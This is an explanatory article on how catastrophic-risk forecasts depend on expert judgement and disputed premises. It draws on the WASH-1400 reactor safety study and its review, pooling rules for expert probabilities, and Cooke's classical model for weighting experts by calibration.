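# Expert judgement and disputed assumptions in forecasts of catastrophic risk

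## What goes into a probability of catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophic risk put a probability on events such as a nuclear war, a pandemic worse than any on record or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, charities and research institutes use these figures to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first. Forecasters have no past human extinctions to count, as insurers count house fires, and smaller disasters may be a poor guide to the largest. They therefore rely on expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists, and on premises about which informed people disagree.

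A person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is informally called p(doom). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a sceptical group of forecasters who put it at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. A gap this large can arise without anyone getting a fact wrong.

### Probability as degree of belief

On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which an event happens over many repetitions, which works for dice and house fires. On the Bayesian view, it is a degree of belief. For example, someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century should find a prize won if the war happens as attractive as the same prize won by drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls in a hundred. According to *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), almost all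 scholars of existential risk accept the Bayesian view, though some policy makers in public health still prefer frequencies.

A degree of belief is personal, but it has to obey the rules of probability, and the person who holds it has to update it by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. In most sciences, researchers soon have enough evidence that their starting beliefs barely affect the result. Evidence about catastrophes is so scarce that the final probability still depends largely on the starting belief.

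Some analysts think a single probability leaves out too much. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides you have seen, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have seen a star on only one side in six, and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure Belief and the four-in-six figure Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance. He wants policymakers to ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and also how strong the evidence is for and against it. He concedes that experts have had more practice at stating probabilities, and that the new questions are also attempts to quantify the unknowable.

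### Data, model, premises, values

A risk estimate combines data, a model that links the data to the catastrophe, premises that the data do not settle, and value judgements about which harms count and over what period.

Even differences in data and models can change an estimate greatly. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two attempts to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on modified influenza viruses. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that containment then fails, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure differed from Fouchier's by a factor of more than ten million. The choice of model can matter as much. Some researchers assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, while others assume that deaths from influenza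 follow an exponential curve, and a power law assigns far more probability to enormous events.

An assumption is a premise of an estimate that would change the result if it were rejected. Many assumptions are harmless. The troublesome ones are contestable, meaning that informed people reject them for reasons the available evidence does not settle. A finding rests on observation, measurement or scored forecasts and does not depend on any disputed premise.

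Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease for the probability that a natural disease would kill a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen, so Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave usable answers that roughly agreed. One still said it was impossible, but explained that public health responses would always be good enough to stop such a disease. The specialist had presumably assumed this from the start, and an estimate of zero alone would have concealed it.

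Defining the event involves value judgements. *Extinction of the human species* lists two thresholds for a "global catastrophe". One proposal sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, which is some 800 million people today. Forecasting panels generally require the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. "Existential catastrophe" is even harder to define, since many writers want it to cover more than extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines definitions based on lost value, lost expected value and the lost potential of humanity, and applying any of these requires a view of what is valuable. Whether an analyst can fully separate facts from values is disputed. The probability also depends on the period it covers, since a steady risk of 1% a year comes to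 63% over a century.

### How one premise moves the total

Take a catastrophe C and a disputed premise T. The law of total probability gives

P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)

where P(C | T) is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the supposition that something else is true. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10% if the premise is true and 0.5% if it is false. They differ only in how much credence they give the premise.

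| Credence in the premise | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% | about 1.0% |
| 30% | 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 0.5% | about 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 0.5% | about 9.1% |

People who agree on both conditional forecasts still reach totals that differ ninefold, and more research on those forecasts would not bring the totals closer. The premise is their crux, a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people closer together. If it were settled, they would all move to either 10% or 0.5%. Real disputes are messier because a forecaster or funder holds premises as part of a worldview, a bundle of empirical, methodological and moral positions. Someone who rejects one premise in an argument therefore often rejects several.

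*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to the assumption, made in every technical risk assessment, that the assessment itself contains no serious mistake. One of its cases is the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Physicists had considered whether the collider might produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of it, and they put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument needed around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times their upper limit for the risk.

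The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year, so the discovery showed that expert arguments fail, but not that this one had understated the danger. The formula also requires the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in an illustration that raises a risk from one in a billion to about one in a million, but they admit that for a later collider "we really have very little idea" what that probability should be.

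### Scoring forecasters, and why rare events barely score anyone

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80 times in 100. The Brier score measures overall accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

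Suppose it rains on four days out of five. A forecaster who said 80% every day has four errors of 0.2 and one of 0.8, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. One who said 99% every day scores about 0.20, and nearly all of that penalty comes from the dry day. One who said 100% on each wet day and 0% on the dry day scores zero. The first and last forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the last is much more useful to somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because those forecasts distinguish the wet days from the dry one.

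Scores of this kind identified the superforecasters, generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which had more than 2,000 people forecast world events, they outperformed specialists in the subject of the forecast. But Beard and colleagues report that the superforecasters' success fell markedly on questions more than 12 months ahead. Organisers can also score specialists on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. But Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to work out how success on short-term questions relates to success on long-term ones.

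Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen is a slow way to compare forecasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%, the probability of fifty years without one is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, under the lower forecast and 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, under the higher one. Fifty such years would therefore favour the lower forecast by only about 1.6 to 1. An observer who started with no preference between the two should then be 61% confident in the lower one. The forecasters' average yearly Brier scores would differ by roughly 0.0001. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe.

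Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, argues for adding near misses to the record of disasters. If asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of records will most likely contain no strike, and an analyst who counts only strikes will underestimate the risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by helps to estimate the true rate. This method helps little with disasters that don't have many near misses to count.

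### Pooling is an assumption too

Without scores to choose between experts, organisers usually combine their probabilities into one using an aggregation rule. Suppose six experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. The median, the middle value when all eleven are ordered, is 0.1%, while the mean is about 9.1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.2%. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the eleventh root of the product of all eleven odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

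If one of the six experts who estimated 0.1% changes her estimate to 20%, the median rises from 0.1% to 20%, while the mean rises to 11.0% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.0%. The median of a divided panel may therefore depend more on who agreed to take part than on the risk.

Each rule suits a different assumption about the experts. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 1%, another who says 10%, and a reader who doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is correct by the total-probability formula. If each expert has a noisy reading of the same evidence, there is a stronger case for the geometric mean of odds. For instance, it gives the same answer whether the estimates are pooled before or after every expert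 updates on the same new fact. Its defenders also point to large sets of ordinary forecasts on which it beat the mean and the median, though those forecasts could be checked against outcomes.

Lohn imagines two experts who are independently 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each has some reason to expect it and neither has any reason not to. If the remainder represents evidence that no catastrophe will come, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard combination rule and 3% under another.

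Pooling can even make a panel's forecasts inconsistent with each other. For example, three experts might give superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a 90%, 50% and 1% chance of arriving, and give extinction a 1%, 10% and 90% chance if it does. The medians multiply to 5%, but the experts' overall probabilities of extinction this way are 0.9%, 5% and 0.9%, with a median of 0.9%. A bigger panel doesn't necessarily help, because pooling tends to cancel independent errors but not the effect of an assumption that most members share.

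### The methods in use

Beard and colleagues first published their survey of this field in December 2019. They collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. They then rated ten methods informally on four criteria.

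| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from, say, our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends past frequencies or multiplies a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Maps combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
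| Bayesian networks | As above, with dependence between the parts | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses climate, epidemic or asteroid models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Asks one person | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many people | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Gives better-scoring experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
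| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or lets them discuss and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability off the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is clearly best. The paper most strongly recommends more enhanced solicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise. It criticises existing practice more sharply than its table suggests, saying that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist, and that many leave out their reasoning or uncertainty because stating it might damage their credibility. One analyst of nuclear war openly selected his evidence to avoid looking "alarmist".

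The survey builds on *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013), which found that no existing estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. The paper compares seven methods, including evidential reasoning, in which the assessor states how much each piece of evidence supports survival and how much it supports extinction, and may leave the rest unassigned. For example, an assessor might judge that human adaptability supports surviving the next thousand years at 30% and not surviving at 10%, leaving 60% unassigned. Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining the methods and showing all the results to a panel before asking for its overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend different perspectives into one and lose what each had to offer.

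Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, answered the survey in 2020, and GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises his reply. He splits the probability into the chance that an event such as a nuclear war happens and the chance that its harm then passes the chosen threshold. The second depends on how well survivors cope, which is a different research subject from how wars start. He also noticed that the methods rated best for results tend to be the hardest to use, as the table shows. He doubts that a probability is always worth calculating, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk, and because decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

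Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between quality and ease but thought the field could improve on both with little effort. They added that the right kind of claim depends on its use, a distinction Rowe and Beard had already drawn in 2018. In their account, an insurer needs an accurate probability, while a ministry setting priorities may only need to know which of two risks is larger. A figure produced to draw attention to a problem may suit neither. They give the example of an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. Rowe and Beard conclude that a risk whose upper bound is 7% a year deserves more attention than one that researchers know to be small, though officials may take such a wide range to mean that nobody knows enough to act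 on it.

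## Nuclear reactors: the first large risk estimates built on expert judgement

Fault trees, one of the methods that Beard and colleagues rated, were first tried on a large scale on nuclear reactors. By March 1972, according to Nuclear News (2021), the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The commission wanted the estimate partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Rasmussen could not base the estimate on past disasters, because no US commercial plant had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity. He proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of component failures that could cause an accident and then combine these probabilities.

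His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about four million dollars. When they finished in October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the older commission's safety work. Engineers usually call the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) WASH-1400, after its document number.

### From pumps and valves to a core melt

Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after shutdown. If the cooling then fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Only such a core melt could release large amounts of radioactivity.

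An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safety system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If several faults must happen together to cause the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one fault is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, with a small correction for overlap.

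In this example with invented numbers, a large cooling pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Emergency cooling needs at least one of two pumps, and both draw water through the same valve.

| Step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail, each failing 1 time in 100 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A worker has left the shared valve shut | – | 1 in 1,000 |
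| Emergency cooling fails | 0.0001 + 0.001 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| The pipe bursts and cooling fails | 0.0001 × 0.0011 | 1.1 in 10 million per year |

The first line holds only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose they came from the same factory and share a defect, so that when one fails there is a one in ten chance that the other fails too. Both pumps now fail one time in 1,000, and the probability of the whole chain nearly doubles. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Maintenance records can show how often a single pump fails, but two pumps fail together so rarely that somebody usually has to use judgement to estimate how often it happens.

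Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, many of them from outside the nuclear industry. The team also had weather records, census figures and data on past evacuations. They had to rely on judgement to estimate how well parts would perform in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident, how often separate parts would fail together, and how likely the steel vessel around the core was to burst. They concluded that a burst vessel was too unlikely to contribute to the overall risk.

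The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected in the United States by about 1980. It estimated that most melts would harm few people or none. By combining possible releases with weather and population data, it put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans. It said its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

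### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC, particularly about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They thought WASH-1400 had made the study of reactor safety more rational and gave the most complete picture available of how accidents might unfold. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain its error bounds were too narrow.

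Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of one procedure used by Rasmussen's team "boggles the mind". The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail one time in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been one in two million. The data gave no reason to prefer either average, but the choice changed the estimate 500-fold.

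They also cited a later estimate by NRC staff. Operators in Germany had found a shutdown system out of action during a test, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. The staff estimated from this that a shutdown system would fail about six of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure.

Several other problems made the uncertainty larger than a factor of five. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of the 98 lacked an automatic pump control that cut the probability of one kind of core melt tenfold. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. The team had also left out workers' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant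 in Alabama in 1975. Including it would have lowered the estimated risk.

The reviewers accepted the use of judgement. They pointed out that betting odds on horses are subjective probabilities and match race results remarkably well. In WASH-1400, engineers had supplied judgements about the individual steps leading to a core melt, mostly of kinds they knew well, rather than guessing its probability directly. But nobody had any experience of a burst reactor vessel, so the reviewers wanted extra caution with any result that depended on one. They also complained that Rasmussen's team had not clearly labelled which numbers were measurements, which came from models and which were opinions, so a reader who rejected one of the opinions could not easily find out how much it affected the results.

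The executive summary made these weaknesses harder to see. Its graphs showed other accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to cause large numbers of deaths. But the reactor curves counted only deaths soon after an accident. A later table gave about 170 extra cancers a year after a one-in-a-million accident, most of them within a few decades. Lewis told the NRC that the document was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have presented it as a summary.

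The reviewers' verdict had critics too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for electricity companies, had also assessed WASH-1400. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the conclusion that the study understated the risk by a factor of less than four, if at all, and more likely overstated it. By contrast, the physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

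### The regulator's retreat, and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC had praised the study as an objective and meaningful estimate of the risk. On 18 January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement, Hendrie (1979), in which the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. They still wanted staff to use the study's method more. Staff could use it to compare the importance of different accident chains or designs, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also receive the Lewis report.

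Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study had therefore identified the right kind of accident, even if its estimate of the overall risk was unreliable.

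The accident was weak evidence about the total rate of melts. If the rate were one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC staff had counted would be about 3%. If it were one per 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, the chance would be about 15%.

NRC researchers then looked for near misses, the kind of evidence that Gordon Woo recommends. They screened 19,400 reports of events at US plants between 1969 and 1979 and identified 52 that had significantly raised the risk of core damage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

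The NRC still uses the method, and its staff combine the numbers with engineering judgement. Researchers have begun to adapt it to AI, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that it works best when analysts can list the possible failures in advance.

### Expert panels and the trouble with one outlier

In the late 1980s the NRC carried out a new study, NUREG-1150, of severe accidents at five US plants. It dealt with expert judgement much more openly. Neither data nor computer models could settle some questions, such as whether the pressure from a melting core would burst the containment building. For these questions, the analysts set up panels of specialists, trained them to state probabilities and had them discuss the evidence before each gave a separate answer.

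The specialists gave probability distributions instead of single best guesses, and wrote down their reasons. The analysts weighted the members of a panel equally, without favouring those who did best on test questions. They then ran their accident models many times with values drawn from the combined distributions, so that the spread in the final risk estimates reflected disagreement among the experts. Outside review also improved. Before the study was final, Taylor sent the commissioners the reports of an NRC committee and an American Nuclear Society committee (*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, 1990).

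Expert panels could still produce contradictory results, as happened in the 1980s with two studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute ran the other for the electricity companies. Livermore's average hazard estimate was much higher at many sites. Much of the gap came from one of its five experts on ground motion, whose model predicted far stronger shaking than the others'. Strong earthquakes are so rare in the region that there were few measurements to test the models against.

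One expert can dominate the mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The mean is about one in 4,800, and the fifth expert contributes 96% of it, while the median is still one in 100,000. Dropping the fifth estimate would bring the mean down to the median, but rarity alone is a poor reason to reject a model, since the fifth expert may have noticed something that the others missed.

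The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to deal with the problem. Robert Budnitz, who had served in Lewis's group, chaired it. In guidance that the NRC published in 1997, the committee blamed such conflicts more on how studies had handled their experts than on seismology. Under the guidance, experts would first act as proponents, each defending one model to the others, and then as evaluators, weighing all the credible models before giving their probabilities.

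The aim was a distribution that represented the range of views in the informed technical community. The person running a large study could use unequal weights if equal ones would misrepresent that range. The guidance also set out four levels of study, with the most elaborate intended for the most important and contested questions. The procedure makes it harder for an analyst to miss a serious disagreement, but it cannot correct a mistake that the whole community shares.

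### What the accident record shows

Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the WASH-1400 rate, that would produce one core melt on average. Three major accidents have involved core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. At Fukushima, three reactor cores melted after a tsunami knocked out their cooling, so the three accidents melted five cores in total.

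| What to count | Events | Reactor-years (rough) | Observed rate | Multiple of the WASH-1400 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| US reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

The count of three accidents is within the factor of four that EPRI allowed, but the count of five reactors is outside that range and at the very edge of the factor of five that Rasmussen's team gave. The team estimated a rate per reactor, which favours counting all five. But the three Fukushima melts had one cause, and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence against the estimate. With one accident expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, which suggests the estimate was too low but is hardly conclusive. But counting only accidents leaves out the common cause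 failures that Lewis and colleagues thought the team had handled badly.

The comparison is also unfair to the study in that it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor very different in design from the US water-cooled reactors Rasmussen's team analysed. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents and four melted reactors, over fewer reactor-years. A looser definition would raise the count, since fuel also partly melted at a few early plants, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

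Defenders of nuclear power argue that the historical rate overstates the present risk because designs and rules have changed. The executive summary made a similar argument in 1975, when it warned against multiplying the risk per reactor by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC did require better operator training and control rooms, and after Fukushima, many regulators required backup equipment that could survive a flood or a long power cut.

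These changes very likely reduced the risk, but reactors haven't yet run long enough since then to measure by how much. In the decade after Fukushima, they ran for roughly 4,400 reactor-years without another core melt. The chance of that is about 80% if the true rate is one melt per 20,000 reactor-years and about 33% if it is one per 4,000, so the result is only 2.4 times as likely under the lower rate.

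### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Core melts are common enough for operating experience to test the estimate, at least roughly. Much smaller probabilities can't be checked that way, so the warning from Ord and colleagues about mistakes in the assessment itself matters most for them. The total-probability formula they use can be applied to the control rods. Suppose you are 90% confident in the geometric mean, which gave one in a billion, and otherwise trust the ordinary average, which gave one in two million. Your probability that all three rods fail should then be 0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.0000005, or about one in 20 million. That is some 50 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the method was wrong. For the core melt estimate of one in 20,000, a 10% chance that the true figure is ten times higher would less than double the combined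 probability.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. The argument is sound only if theory, model and calculation all hold. With A for the argument being sound,

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculations can also be wrong. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error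 rate of about one in 1,000 per simple calculation.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive, keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 would require a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in ten million. If there was a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety case, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that established this, but they praised the safety analysis for offering three separate lines of defence, since a mistake in one would not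 invalidate the others.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a published risk estimate is almost zero, a flawed calculation is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly every other possible value is higher. They accept that for ordinary probabilities the error could just as easily go either way. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the correction but gives little indication of its size. A flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, so the size of the correction depends on how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails.

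Others object that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their example, even a reader who thinks it 90% likely that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that published figures should stand, would have to raise a one in a billion risk to about one in ten million.

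## Scoring experts on questions with known answers, and the ice-sheet forecasts

To correct for expert error in the way Ord and colleagues suggest, analysts need some idea of how often experts are wrong. They can't yet score a forecast of sea level in 2100, but they can ask the same experts about quantities that have already been measured or soon will be. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that uses the answers to these "seed questions" to decide how much weight to give each expert. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics.

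Psychologists had already shown that people's stated ranges are usually too narrow. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. The answers fell outside those ranges roughly 40% of the time instead of 2%, and training only about halved the misses. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, reviewed this work in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). In the results he presented from 21 studies with more than 8,000 questions, the share of misses was usually far above the ideal.

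Scientists are also overconfident in their own fields. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites past estimates of the speed of light, the mass of the electron and Avogadro's number as examples. Weather forecasters do much better when they predict rain, perhaps because they find out the next day whether they were right.

### How the classical model works

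For every seed question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

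The three numbers create four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the share of true values that actually fell into each bin, s₁ to s₄. As *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains, the mismatch over N questions is

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch of at least r by luck. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives an approximate value. A score near 1 means the answers fit the stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

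An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the truth. In the simplest version, the information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the share of that interval's width taken up by bin i. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight at all.

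In this invented example, two experts answer the same ten questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert A always answers 20, 50 and 80, and Expert B always answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Between the 5th and the median | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Between the median and the 95th | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
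| Above the 95th percentile | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mismatch r | 1.50 | 10.62 | |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 | |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | |
| Calibration × information | 0.155 | 0.016 | |
| Weight | 91% | 9% | |

For Expert A, r is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)), or about 1.50. The empty bin adds nothing. Expert B is five times as informative, but half the true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, and the calibration penalty is much larger than the reward for narrow ranges. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B.

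The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions of interest. Suppose A and B give their usual answers to one such question, and the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. A then gives a 5% chance of a value above 80, and B gives 2.5%. Equal weights would produce an average of 3.75%, while the performance weights produce about 4.8%.

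Averaging experts' percentiles is easier than pooling their distributions but can give badly wrong results. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of one expert with a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another with a range from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

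The cut-off is there partly to encourage honesty, because it means experts who want the highest expected score over many questions do best by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts usually try each possible value and keep the one whose pooled distribution scores best on the seed questions, which often leaves most of a panel with no weight.

### What the collected panels show

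Cooke and colleagues collected 49 panels from 2006 onwards, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The subjects included volcanoes, invasive carp in Lake Erie and mistakes by air traffic controllers. Only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed a statistical test of their calibration at the usual 5% level. Most panels had one or two experts who would have passed, and the best calibration score in a panel was generally at least 10,000 times the worst.

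Some of that spread could have been luck, since an expert may be tired or may happen to know the answers to several questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the experts didn't differ in skill, only two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about one panel in five.

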